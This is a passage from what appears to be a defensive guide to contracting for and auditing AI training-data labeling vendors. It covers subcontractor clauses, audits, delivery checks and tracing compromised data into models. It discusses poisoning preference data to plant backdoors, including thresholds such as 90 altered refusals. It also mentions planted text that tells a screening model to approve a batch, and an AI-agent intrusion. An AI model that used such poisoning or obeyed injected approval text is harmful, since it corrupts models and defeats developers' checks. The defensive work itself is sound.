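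Even for a hiring tool, it is unclear whether the rule reaches second-tier firms such as D. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that a provider can't make an agreement with a supplier it can't identify. The paper recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Those suppliers would get what they need from their own suppliers through back-to-back contracts, which repeat the same duties at each tier. This is practical, but D's duties would then depend on what B negotiates. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series, and large suppliers would benefit from a narrow duty. Schnurr writes in a personal capacity, though, and the point about unidentified suppliers holds regardless of who makes it.

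The amended EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 25(4), according to the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. During negotiations over the amendments, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to make these breaches punishable. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. However, the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the duties for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

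The Act also lets the EU's AI Office publish voluntary model contract terms, and guidelines on value-chain responsibilities are in preparation, according to a Council of the EU document. A contract that runs past 2027 should give the developer a right to renegotiate if the guidance changes what the developer needs from the vendor.

### Who counts as a subcontractor

B could call D a staffing partner, a platform or a supplier, and claim that it has no subcontractors. The definition should therefore depend on what a firm does with the data. One possible wording is:

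> "Subcontractor" means any firm or person that creates, reviews, changes or can view an Item, or that supplies people who do. It does not include an individual whom the Vendor itself engages and pays.

| Who handles the item | Is it a subcontractor? |
|---|---|
| A freelance pharmacist whom B hires and pays | No |
| A staffing agency whose workers B supervises | Yes |
| A gig platform that recruits and pays annotators | Yes |
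| B's sister company in another country | Yes |
| A cousin who does tasks under the pharmacist's login | Yes, and B has broken the contract if it didn't get approval |
| The company that hosts B's labeling software | Yes, if its staff can view items |

Under DORA's subcontracting rules, companies in the financial firm's own group count as subcontractors. A labeling contract should likewise count companies in the vendor's group, or the vendor could pass work to a sister company without asking the client. Freelancers are outside the definition of a subcontractor because approving hundreds of them individually would be impractical. The contract should still require each freelancer to have an annotator ID, accept confidentiality terms and do the work personally.

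Vendors often want to limit the definition to firms that do a "material" part of the work, but an attack may need only a small share of the labels. In the poisoning experiments, altering 1 or 2% of the preference pairs was sometimes enough, so a firm with 3% of the pairs could do serious damage and still fall below a 10% materiality threshold. A vendor has a better case for leaving out services that store only encrypted files and can't read them.

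### Approval or notice

If the developer must approve each subcontractor in advance, it can reject a firm with poor security or one that already works for another of its vendors. The weaker option is for the vendor to give notice of each subcontractor and the developer to have a right to object. DORA combines the two. The supplier must wait until the customer approves or the notice period ends without an objection, so a customer that doesn't answer in time has accepted the subcontractor.

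Vendors reasonably complain about the delay. In the example purchase, B has six weeks, and each of D's 60 annotators has to work 125 hours. If B gives 30 days' notice on the first day, D has 12 days left, and its annotators would have to work more than 10 hours every day. With five days' notice, they would have to work about three and a half hours a day. The developer can reduce the problem by approving several backup firms before the project starts and answering other requests within a few days.

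B may never ask for approval, so an approval clause keeps data from an unapproved firm only when something else blocks that firm's access. If all labeling happens in the developer's own tool, the developer can open accounts only for people whose firm is on the approved list. D's staff could still borrow B's accounts, but they would need B's continuing help, and the developer might notice the shared logins.

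### Passing duties down

D's contract with B should contain the same rules on confidentiality, access, records, incidents and audits as B's contract with the developer. Otherwise B could promise the developer strong controls that D has mostly not agreed to. The developer should ask for a signed copy of D's contract, with the prices blacked out, before D starts work.

A small subcontractor may not be able to accept the whole contract. If the developer requires every firm to carry $5 million of insurance and pay for an annual security audit, the 20-person firm of pharmacists might turn down the job. The developer can pass down the duties that protect its data and leave the insurance to B. But B shouldn't be free to rewrite the duties it passes down, because small changes accumulate from tier to tier. For example, "report any suspected incident" might become "report any confirmed incident",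 and then "report any serious incident".

Flow-down can also fail because a clause is hard to enforce. D may be in a country whose courts are slow or would not recognize the developer's rights. So the developer should keep B fully responsible for D's work, as under the GDPR. B then can't avoid liability for false labels by blaming D, although it may still be unable to pay for the damage.

### Where the work happens and who owns the firm

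The contract should specify where people may view the data as well as where it may be stored, because a limit on storage alone may still let annotators elsewhere read it. It should also prohibit downloads unless the developer agrees to them.

Aero Turbine, a California company, worked for the US Air Force. In 2019, Aero Turbine and its private-equity owner, Gallant, allegedly gave files containing protected defense information to a software company in Egypt whose staff were not authorized to have them, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Justice Department announced that the two companies would pay $1.75 million to resolve their liability for knowingly failing to meet the contract's cybersecurity requirements. The government gave them credit for reporting the problem themselves.

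Vendors resist location limits because experts are spread across countries and time zones. A rule that all annotators must be in the United States may make it impossible to find someone to write medical answers in Icelandic. Location limits are also easy to evade, since a person with a rented account and a residential proxy can appear to be in a permitted location. For the most sensitive prompts, the developer may have to pay for work in a supervised office.

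The contract should also require advance notice of any change in control of the vendor, and let the developer leave without penalty. Scale AI's customers might have wanted such a right when Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in the company, but a clause triggered only by majority ownership would not have applied. A better clause would also cover a large minority stake or a board seat held by a competitor.

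Some contracts refer to a government list of banned companies instead, but a list can change or be challenged in court. In July 2026, a court order made the US government temporarily waive one procurement ban connected with Alibaba, according to the memo *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) from the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). Officials still had to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes. A developer that relies on such a list should specify which version counts and what happens while a company challenges its listing.

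### Records for each item

The contract should define the developer's purchase as items with their records, so that a pair missing its annotator ID, firm ID or original label is an incomplete delivery. This gives B an immediate reason to comply, because the developer can refuse to pay for incomplete items without first proving a loss. The contract should also require B to keep the annotator's original label when a reviewer changes it.

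B might object that the records reveal how it organizes its workforce, which competitors would like to know. Random IDs solve much of this problem. The developer can also promise not to use the records to recruit B's annotators. That promise removes one of B's reasons for hiding D, the fear of losing D to its customer.

B could still put its own firm ID on D's items, but that would be a false statement rather than an omission, and easier to prove in a dispute than a vague failure to cooperate.

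### Reporting incidents

Many contracts require a vendor to report unauthorized access to data, but that might not cover an intruder who changes labels without copying anything. The defense clause is better here because it defines a compromise to include modification and destruction, but it limits cyber incidents to actions taken through computer networks. A manager who tells annotators to accept a chatbot's choice hasn't attacked a network, so a labeling contract should separately require the vendor to report invented, altered or selectively deleted items.

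Deadlines also add up across tiers. Suppose each firm has 72 hours from discovering a problem to tell the firm that hired it. If D waits three days to tell B, and B waits three days to tell the developer, the developer hears on day six. A third tier would add three more days. The intruder at Mercor had access for only six days. Under the defense clause, a subcontractor reports straight to the defense department within 72 hours of discovery and gives the report number to the company above it. The developer can set up similar direct reporting by giving every approved firm an emergency contact and the project's codename.

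Vendors prefer to investigate a security incident before reporting it, because an early report may be wrong and can frighten customers. The contract can allow a short first notice within 24 hours, covering only what the vendor suspects and which projects might be affected, with a fuller report later. The first notice should not require the vendor to admit fault. However, the 24 hours begin only when the vendor discovers the incident, so a vendor that doesn't check its logs may never have to report one.

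Early notice can prevent further harm by letting the developer cancel logins and hold back recent batches, but it can't recover prompts that an intruder has already copied.

### The right to audit

B will probably offer its SOC 2 report in place of an audit by the developer. If B does allow an audit, it may insist on 30 days' notice, no more than one visit a year and no access to payroll. These limits protect other customers and reduce the time B's staff spend with auditors. But 30 days' notice also gives B time to delete files, and payroll is one of the few places where an auditor might find evidence of a hidden subcontractor.

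A workable compromise is one routine audit a year with 30 days' notice, and an additional audit within five working days if the developer has a specific reason for concern, such as unexplained hours, a reported incident, or an unknown firm in an attestation. The vendor must preserve its records from the moment it receives the notice.

An independent auditor can examine the vendor's payroll and its projects for other customers, and tell the developer only what concerns the developer's own order. Schnurr suggests a similar role for trusted third parties when suppliers hold information too sensitive to share with the provider of a high-risk system. The developer should choose the auditor, or at least be able to reject the vendor's choice.

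An audit right does little if nobody uses it. The defense department's July 2026 memo kept the security requirements in DFARS 252.204-7012, but it suspended the planned second phase of a certification program and let officials accept self-assessments, which made outside checking of contractors less certain. A developer that never audits its vendors similarly relies on their word.

### Remedies and the liability cap

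DORA's rules let a financial firm reserve the right to end the contract if the supplier changes its subcontracting after the firm objected, changes it without approval before the notice period is over, or subcontracts an important service when the contract didn't allow it. B's use of D would fit the third ground. But a developer in the middle of a training project may need B's remaining pharmacists, so it should also have the right to suspend access, withhold payment, and get new labels at B's expense.

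Vendors usually ask for time to fix a breach before the customer can end the contract. That is fair for a late delivery but makes less sense for an undisclosed subcontractor, because D will already have seen the prompts by the time B stops using it. The contract could make the vendor pay a fixed sum for each item an unapproved firm handles, so the developer doesn't have to prove its exact loss. At $5 an item, D's 36,000 items would cost B $180,000. The sum needs to be a reasonable estimate of the loss, because courts in many common-law countries may refuse to enforce one that is only a penalty.

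The liability cap, the most a vendor will pay under the contract, often matters more than the list of remedies. Suppose B charges $12 per preference pair and $90 per demonstration:

60,000 × $12 + 12,000 × $90 = $720,000 + $1,080,000 = $1.8 million

If D's altered data forces the developer to repeat $5 million of training and B's liability is capped at its fees, the developer bears at least $3.2 million of the cost. It may bear all $5 million, because contracts commonly exclude "indirect" losses and B can argue that retraining is one. The developer should therefore have the contract list investigation, relabeling and retraining as direct losses. It should also exclude refunds from the cap, so that refunding the $360,000 paid for D's pairs doesn't reduce what B owes for other damage.

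B might accept a higher cap for breaches of confidentiality or label integrity. A cap of three times the fees would be $5.4 million, enough to cover the loss in this example. But B may not have $5.4 million, and its insurer may refuse to cover deliberate concealment. Unlimited liability is therefore less valuable than it seems, and it may drive away vendors that take contracts seriously while attracting those that don't expect to pay. A developer with limited bargaining power should use it to secure access controls before asking for a higher cap.

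### Leaving a vendor without losing the evidence

A standard exit clause requires the vendor to return the developer's data and delete every copy within, say, 30 days. This helps keep the data confidential, but if the vendor also deletes the original labels and login records, the developer may never find out who altered an item. The clause should therefore require the vendor to hand over these records before deleting anything.

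The defense clause requires contractors to preserve images of affected systems and relevant network data for at least 90 days after they report an incident. That may be too short for training data. Suppose B reports a break-in in April, the developer trains a model on B's data in July, and the model behaves strangely in December. The required 90 days would have ended around the time training started. If B had not reported the break-in, the clause would not have required it to preserve the evidence at all.

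Vendors object that keeping logs for years is expensive and conflicts with their duty to delete workers' personal data. The developer can instead receive the logs with each batch and store them itself, with random IDs in place of names. The developer would then still have the logs if the vendor went bankrupt, and the vendor couldn't edit them after a dispute began.

When the contract ends, the developer should cancel B's accounts and keys itself instead of waiting for B to confirm that it has stopped using them. A signed deletion certificate may support a later claim if B kept a copy of the data, but it can't prove that no copy exists.

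### The risk of becoming an employer

If a developer closely controls a vendor's annotators, a court may treat the two companies as joint employers, making both responsible for matters such as unpaid wages. The tests differ between countries, and within the United States between laws and states. They commonly consider who can hire and fire the worker, who sets pay and schedules, who supervises the work, and who keeps the employment records.

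If D didn't pay its 60 annotators for 10 hours of training each, at $60 an hour, it would owe them $36,000. If D couldn't pay and a court found the developer to be a joint employer, the developer might have to pay instead. That amount would be small compared with the price of the order. But the same claim from 30,000 annotators would come to $18 million, so a large developer's lawyers have good reason to worry about terms that it uses with every vendor.

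They might respond by removing every clause that mentions annotators, which would be an overreaction. A customer can protect its data without running the annotators' working lives:

| Security need | Riskier way to meet it | Safer way to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out a suspect account | Order the vendor to fire the annotator | Block the account and ask the vendor to investigate |
| Know who does the work | Interview and select every annotator | Set required qualifications and have the vendor verify them |
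| Spot a borrowed login | Supervise annotators' screens all day | Log access to the developer's items |
| Discourage rushing | Set annotators' schedules and hourly pay | Test the work and require the vendor to obey wage laws |

The safer methods don't remove the risk, because a court can look at what happened as well as what the contract says. If the developer's engineers send annotators daily instructions over Slack, a clause calling the annotators independent won't help much. The safer methods also provide somewhat less security, because a vendor might investigate a suspect annotator badly or claim to have checked a pharmacist's license when it hasn't.

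Annotators may see joint employment as a benefit, since it would give them a second company to claim wages from if D disappeared. Some security measures are also worth a higher legal risk. For example, if annotators can read the plans for an unreleased model, the developer may prefer to employ them directly and supervise them openly.

### An audit of vendor B

In this hypothetical audit, the developer's contract with B includes the definition of a subcontractor given above, prior approval and a five-day audit right. The developer notices that B's declared staff could have worked only 7,500 of the 15,000 hours its delivery required, and that B's SOC 2 report mentions an unnamed "provider of supplementary labeling services". Either concern would justify an audit, so the developer sends B a notice that lists both and tells it to preserve its records.

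The developer draws the sample from its own copy of the delivery, so that B can't choose easy items. It picks 60 demonstrations and 60 pairs at random. Even if a hidden subcontractor had made only 5% of the pairs, the chance of picking none of them would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The independent auditor then asks B for five sets of records:

- the labeling tool's login and upload logs
- the original labels for the sampled items, with every later change
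- payroll and payments to freelancers for the six weeks of the project
- invoices from every other firm B paid during that time
- B's contracts with those firms, with unrelated terms blacked out

For 29 of the demonstrations and 32 of the pairs, the auditor can find no login session in which anyone at B did the work. All 61 items arrived in bulk uploads from one administrator's account. From the sample, the auditor estimates that between about 41% and 65% of B's pairs were uploaded this way. This shows that the problem is large but doesn't identify all the affected items, so the auditor asks for the complete upload log.

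The invoices name D, which billed B $270,000 for "language services". At $9 per pair, that would pay for exactly 30,000 pairs. The upload log contains 30,000 pairs and 6,000 demonstrations from the same account. B's contract with D has a confidentiality clause but does not require D to report incidents, keep records or allow audits.

The auditor interviews the administrator, a team leader, someone from B's finance office and five annotators the auditor picked. The administrator says D sent finished files every Friday and B converted them to its own format. The annotators have never heard of D. B's project manager argues that D was only a staffing partner and that someone at the developer had approved the arrangement on a call. But D supplied people who created items, so it meets the contract's definition of a subcontractor. The contract also requires written approval, and neither company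 can produce any.

The auditor concludes that B used D for 36,000 items without approval and gave those items B's firm ID. The audit has not established whether D's labels are false or whether B meant to harm the developer. A short-staffed vendor could have done the same to meet a deadline.

The developer's auditor would next question people at D, but D never agreed to admit the auditor. B could ask D to cooperate, but D has already been paid and may see no reason to. The developer is still withholding $90,000 of B's payment for D's pairs. It can offer to release some of that once D provides its login records and original labels, and B can pay D part of the released money for its trouble. The developer should state in writing that releasing the money doesn't approve D after the fact, or B may later argue that the developer gave up its claim. Until D's records arrive, the developer should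 keep all 36,000 items out of training.

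## Checking the data on delivery

The audit of vendor B began with unexplained hours and a vague line in a SOC 2 report. The developer can also look for trouble in the delivered files before it trains anything on them. A workable order is:

1. Receive the delivery into quarantine, on isolated machines.
2. Verify the signatures and hashes.
3. Check each item's provenance record, the attached data that says who made, reviewed and changed it, when, and at which firm.
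4. Scan code and training environments before running them.
5. Compare the labels from different firms.
6. Have experts inspect a sample.
7. Release the data for training in stages.

Software can do most of the first four steps, so a bad delivery may fail before the developer pays an expert to read any of it.

### Government advice on supplied data

In May 2025, NSA, CISA and FBI issued joint guidance with Australian, British and New Zealand agencies. It advises buyers to verify a dataset before taking it in and to sign it on arrival. It also suggests requiring providers to certify that their systems contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate is weak evidence if the vendor has never checked its systems for compromised data.

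Much of the guidance on outside data is about material scraped from the web, and some of it does not suit bought labels. For example, the agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, a hundred times as much clean data hardly weakened a backdoor.

In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, published guidance on AI supply chains. The agency recommends using reputable suppliers, documenting how data is collected, and reviewing and filtering data before training. It also warns that preventing data problems often works better than detecting them afterward.

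In March 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a revised edition of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The revision added advice on quarantining and testing data, testing models' performance, and revising risk management. The guidance also recommends that organizations obtain an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the components that make up an AI system.

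The new edition is more cautious about how common poisoning is. The first cited research finding that about 25% of organizations had been victims, while the second says only "several organisations". Since poisoning is hard to detect, any such survey depends on what companies noticed. Neither edition gives a method for finding poisoned items or says how many to inspect.

### Quarantine

Just opening a dataset can be dangerous. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The intruder, an autonomous system of AI agents, used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processed datasets. It exploited a loader that ran code from outside and a flaw in how the machine handled a dataset's configuration. It then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no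 sign that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets.

An attacker who controlled a labeling vendor could try the same thing on the vendor's customers. The quarantine machines should therefore hold no keys worth stealing and have no connection to the training systems. The developer can also require preference pairs in plain text, which a program can read without executing anything. The March 2026 edition from the Australian Signals Directorate advises storing outside data on dedicated isolated systems, scanning it automatically, and moving it only after it passes basic security checks.

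The NSA, CISA and FBI advise buyers not to store suspicious data. For a purchased delivery, however, it is better to keep one copy in quarantine, because the developer may need it to find out what happened or to justify withholding payment.

### What a signature proves

Before delivery, the vendor's software computes a hash of every file. It lists each file's location and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes for AI models. The vendor signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else should have. The developer recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the vendor's public key. If someone changed even one label in transit, the hashes won't match.

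The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has released version 1.0 of a program that signs AI models of any size. A talk at SciPy 2025, a conference on scientific computing, described extending it to datasets.

According to *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards agency NIST, a signature assures the recipient that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody has modified it since. The developer can also show the signature to a court or arbitrator, so B would have trouble denying that it delivered a particular file.

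A signature does not prove that a label was honest. Suppose that on Tuesday one of D's annotators marks the answer approving ibuprofen as better, and on Friday B signs the batch. The developer's check will succeed, because the file still contains exactly what B signed. Australia's October 2025 guidance likewise says that a signature or hash lets a buyer check data against its source but doesn't cover changes made before the source published it. Google (2025) similarly says that users can trust signed AI models only if nobody has compromised the systems that trained them.

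How much a signature reveals depends on who signs and when.

| Who signs, and when | Changes the check would expose | Changes it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator, on submitting a label | Any later edit that nobody signed | A label the annotator knew was false |
| D, on sending files to B | Edits at B | Anything done inside D |
| B, on exporting the order | Edits after export | Anything done inside B or D |
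| The developer, on arrival | Edits in the developer's own storage | Anything done before arrival |

The developer should ask for the annotators' signatures as well as B's, and make sure that B's administrators can't use the annotators' keys. For a batch of labels, who controls the keys matters more than which signature algorithm is used. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, and NIST has published a standard for them.

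An interrupted upload will also fail a hash check, so a failed check doesn't prove an attack. The developer can ask for a new copy and compare the two. If they differ in 40 labels about one painkiller, an interrupted upload is probably not the cause.

### Provenance records and code

A program can check that every item has an annotator ID, an approved firm ID and the original label, and that the times make sense, for example that nobody approved a label before an annotator entered it. This check would have caught B on the day of delivery if B had uploaded D's 36,000 items without working times. Items with invented times would probably have passed, unless B had carelessly given every judgment the same time, such as exactly six minutes. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, methods that would record every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development.

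Bought training environments need different checks because they are programs. The developer can scan them for malware, read the code, and run them on a disposable machine with fake credentials to see whether they try to send anything out. A malware scan won't find a grader that rewards wrong answers, so someone also has to test the grader.

A developer might use a language model to screen text for signs of poisoning. Australia's guidance warns that poisoned data can contain text that a model mistakes for its own instructions. An item could tell the screening model to approve the whole batch, so that model should not have the power to release data. A clean result is also weak evidence that the batch is safe. Boisvert and colleagues tested classifiers on agent traces they had altered directly, and none caught more than 8% of them.

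### Gold questions and duplicate orders

If the developer inserts the gold questions itself and scores the answers separately for each subcontractor, a bad one can't hide in its vendor's average. Suppose that honest annotators get 95% of gold questions right and that D switches the labels on 2,000 of its 30,000 pairs at random. D's score falls to:

95% − 6.7% × (95% − 5%) ≈ 89%

With 1,500 gold questions among D's pairs, chance would rarely move the score by much more than a point. But if the file credits all of B's work to one firm, the developer sees only B's average of 92%, which might look like slightly careless work. With 250 switched labels, D's score falls to about 94%, which an honest firm could easily get.

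The developer can secretly send the same ordinary pairs to two vendors and compare their labels. This can cover more subjects than its gold questions do, because the developer doesn't need to know the right answers in advance. Suppose honest annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. If one vendor switches a label, the chance of agreement on that pair falls to 32%.

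When D switches 6.7% of its labels at random, its overall agreement with vendor C falls only from 68% to 65.6%. The developer would need about 2,400 shared pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest firm. Labeling those pairs a second time would cost $28,800, at $12 per pair.

Duplicates work much better when they focus on a single topic. If D switches every label about one drug and the developer sends 50 of those pairs to both firms, the firms will agree on about 16 instead of 34. The developer has to guess the topic, so it might choose subjects where an attacker has most to gain, such as named products and refusals of harmful requests.

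Measuring agreement can also miss a slant. If both answers in each pair are medically sound, honest annotators might choose the one that names a certain brand in half of the pairs. C would then agree with D on 50% of pairs whether D chose honestly or picked the brand every time. The developer should also compare how often each firm chooses the answer that names the brand.

Duplicate orders, like majority votes, fail if the vendors share a subcontractor. They also expose each prompt to another firm, so for secret prompts the developer can have its own staff supply the second set of labels.

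### Honest disagreement between countries

Firms can disagree sharply without anyone cheating. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, studied 4 million judgments about facial expressions in videos. Annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labeled the same videos on the same platform with the same template. The researchers measured agreement as:

Agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

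A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The between-city score compares each annotator only with people in the other city.

| Label | Cities | Agreement within each city | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 |
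| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 |

Annotators in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur agreed fairly well about contentment with colleagues in their own city, but not at all with annotators in the other city. A developer that treated this disagreement as a sign of tampering would have wrongly accused the annotators in one of the cities.

Awe also has a low score between cities, but this is because annotators within each city hardly agreed either. Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing the between-city score by the square root of the product of the two within-city scores. This gives −0.06 for contentment and 0.69 for awe, so for awe the two groups were fairly similar and the label was hard to apply.

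Pharmacists probably disagree less about warfarin than people do about faces, but they can still disagree in good faith. An American pharmacist might prefer an answer that recommends acetaminophen to one that recommends paracetamol, although they are the same drug. Two vendors may also have translated the instructions differently or be working from different versions, so the developer should check that the instructions match before comparing the annotators.

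Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted annotators relabel a random sample, with at least two labels per item. If a firm's annotators agree with one another much more than the trusted ones do, they may be colluding, or their instructions may be too simple. If the firm's annotators agree much less, the instructions may be vague or some annotators unqualified. For a firm abroad, at least some of the trusted annotators should come from that firm's country.

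Running many comparisons produces false alarms even if everyone is honest. Suppose the developer compares four firms on 50 topics each and investigates any result that would occur by chance at most 5% of the time. That makes 200 tests and about 10 expected false alarms. Repeating those 10 tests on new pairs would reduce the expected number to about 0.5. The developer should repeat the tests before confronting a firm, and certainly before excluding a whole country.

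### How many items to inspect

Border inspectors who check plants for pests have a similar problem. NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, points out that a sample can never prove that a pest is absent, only that infestation is probably below a certain level. According to NAPPO, the international sampling standard accounts for the chance that an inspector examines an infested plant and misses the pest.

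For labels, let *r* be the share of items that someone has altered and *q* the chance that a reviewer recognizes an altered item. The chance that one randomly chosen item is altered and the reviewer recognizes it is *rq*, so the chance of finding nothing in one item is 1 − *rq*. The chance of finding nothing in *n* items is (1 − *rq*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one altered item, this must be no more than 5%:

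(1 − *rq*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *rq*)

The result is rounded up. When *rq* is small, *n* is close to 3/(*rq*), so halving either the share of altered items or the reviewer's chance of spotting one roughly doubles the number of items to inspect. The formula treats each choice as independent, but in practice a reviewer wouldn't inspect the same item twice, which slightly lowers the number required.

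If D has switched 2,000 labels, *r* is 2,000/30,000 among D's own pairs and 2,000/200,000 across the whole order. The costs below assume that a pharmacist paid $60 an hour spends six minutes on each pair.

| Altered pairs | Pairs sampled from | Reviewer recognizes every one (*q* = 1) | Reviewer recognizes one in ten (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | D's 30,000 | 44 ($264) | 448 ($2,688) |
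| 2,000 | All 200,000 | 299 ($1,794) | 2,995 ($17,970) |
| 250 | D's 30,000 | 358 ($2,148) | 3,594 ($21,564) |
| 250 | All 200,000 | 2,396 ($14,376) | 23,965 ($143,790) |

Sampling only D's pairs reduces the number of items to check by a factor of nearly seven, but the developer has to know that D is the firm to inspect. If any of the four firms might have altered 2,000 pairs, the developer needs 149 items from A, 44 each from B's own staff and D, and 59 from C, for a total of 296, almost the same as the pooled sample. Dividing the sample by firm still ensures that enough of each firm's work is checked. If hours, gold questions or an audit point to one firm, the developer can save money by sampling only that firm's work.

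Knowing which topic to inspect can reduce the number of items to review even further. In the earlier example, D needed to alter 90 refusals of harmful requests to plant a backdoor. With *q* = 1, finding one takes a sample of 1,330 items from all 40,000 demonstrations, 199 from D's 6,000, or 21 from D's 675 refusals. A reviewer would usually recognize an altered refusal, because the answer helps with a harmful request.

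### What a reviewer can recognize

A pharmacist would notice that someone had marked the answer approving ibuprofen as better, but might assume the annotator had made a mistake. For a slant toward one brand, *q* could be near zero. The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly warn that some edits to web data look valid to human reviewers but still affect what a model learns.

The developer can estimate *q* by secretly planting altered pairs among those the reviewers inspect. If the reviewers recognize 5 out of 50, the best estimate is 0.1, but the true value could plausibly be from about 0.03 to 0.22. At 0.03, the developer would need to sample about 1,500 of D's pairs instead of 448. A real attacker may make subtler changes than the developer's test does, so it is safer to plan for the low end of that range.

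The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the reviewer recognizes 10% of altered pairs and wrongly suspects 5% of honest ones. Among 448 of D's pairs, the reviewer would flag about 24, of which about 3 would be altered and 21 honest. If D had altered nothing, the total would be almost the same, about 22.

The developer therefore has to look at what the flagged pairs have in common. It is worth investigating if most come from two annotators, or if a reviewer at D changed the label on every flagged pair about one drug, but a few unrelated mistakes probably aren't. The developer can then draw a second sample from the suspicious group, where any altered items should be more common.

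### Releasing the data in stages

When a delivery passes the checks, the developer can first use it in a trial model that no customer uses. To see whether one firm's data has an unusual effect, the developer can train small models on different subsets and compare their answers to the same prompts. Australia's guidance recommended such comparisons in 2025. The 2026 edition adds that they may be impractical where the risk is low, because they are complex and take more resources. It also warns that the comparison is invalid if the reference data is poisoned too, so the test prompts and expected answers should come from a firm that supplied none of the training data.

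A good result with the first 10% of the data doesn't show that the rest is safe. In the experiments with customer-service agents, 80 poisoned traces had almost no effect, but 100 made the attack succeed nearly every time. If D spread 2,000 altered pairs evenly through its delivery, the first stage would contain about 200, perhaps too few to change the model. The trial model could also have an undetected backdoor that works with more data, because the developer's prompts are unlikely to include the trigger. The developer should repeat the tests after each larger release.

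Each released batch should keep its firm and annotator IDs, and the developer should pay the amount it held back only after the last stage is over. If the developer keeps accepted data in the kind of ledger that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, it should check the ledger's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the agencies say to abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

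## Tracing a compromised vendor's data into models

A developer may learn of a compromise only after it has trained on the data. In this version of the example purchase, D's items pass every check on delivery, and the developer uses them to train a chatbot. In September, D discovers that an intruder had a manager's password during the project. D tells B, and B tells the developer.

### The first day

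1. Stop ingestion. The developer halts any job that copies D's items into a new dataset and pauses training runs that use them. It can save a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, and resume from there if the run turns out to be unaffected.
2. Revoke access. It cancels D's logins and keys, and any of B's that D's staff could have used.
3. Preserve the evidence. It turns off automatic deletion, tells B and D to do the same, and copies the logs, the original deliveries and the checkpoints.
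4. Fix the earliest date on which the compromise could have begun.
5. List every item that the intruder could have touched.

The developer should revoke access before copying the logs, because an intruder with a working key could delete them in the meantime. But if canceling an account also erases its history, the developer should copy that history first.

The earliest date an intruder could have had access is often before the first suspicious login. Suppose the project ran for six weeks from May 4. D finds a login from an unfamiliar country on June 4, and learns that the manager typed the password into a fake login page on June 1. The developer should use June 1, since the intruder may have logged in before June 4 without looking unusual. D sent its finished files to B every Friday, so the work it sent by May 29 had left its systems before the password was stolen. That leaves the last two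 weeks' work to trace, about 2,000 demonstrations and 10,000 pairs.

The developer should examine those 12,000 items first but keep all 36,000 of D's items on the list, because the intruder could have had another way in or edited D's logs. If D's owner turns out to be responsible, every item is suspect, regardless of its date.

### Listing the items, with and without firm IDs

If every item carries the ID of the firm that made it, the developer can find a compromised subcontractor's work with one search. But if the vendor delivered everything under its own name, the developer has to treat all of the vendor's items as suspect.

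| | With item-level firm IDs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect demonstrations | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Suspect preference pairs | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 36,000 | 72,000 |
| Share of the order | 15% | 30% |
| Cost of relabeling the pairs, at $6 each | $180,000 | $360,000 |
| Random pairs to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one of 2,000 altered pairs | 44 | 89 |

The last row is correct only if the reviewer recognizes every altered pair. Without the IDs, the developer also sets aside 36,000 items from B's own staff, for which it paid $900,000.

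B's upload log could shrink the list again. In the hypothetical audit, the log recorded 36,000 items arriving in bulk from one administrator's account. If B deleted the log over the summer, the list stays at 72,000 items. If A or C also used D without saying so, even that list is incomplete.

### From D's pairs to later models

The developer next has to find every dataset and model it made from the suspect items. To do this, it needs a lineage record, which shows what each dataset and model was made from. For each training run, the record should list the exact version of every dataset, the model the run started from and the model it produced. It should also identify the model that wrote, scored or filtered each synthetic dataset.

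With that record, the developer can search mechanically. It marks every dataset that contains a suspect item, then every model trained on a marked dataset or built from a marked model. It also marks every dataset that a marked model generated, scored or filtered, and repeats these steps until it finds nothing new to mark.

Suppose the first chatbot wrote 500,000 answers, the reward model picked the best 300,000, and the developer trained a second chatbot on those.

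| What the developer made | How D's work reached it | Training items with D's firm ID |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | It learned from all 200,000 pairs | 30,000 |
| First chatbot | It learned from the demonstrations, then from the reward model's scores | 6,000 |
| 300,000 synthetic answers | The first chatbot wrote them and the reward model chose them | Not applicable: none of the answers has D's ID |
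| Second chatbot | It learned from the synthetic answers | 0 |

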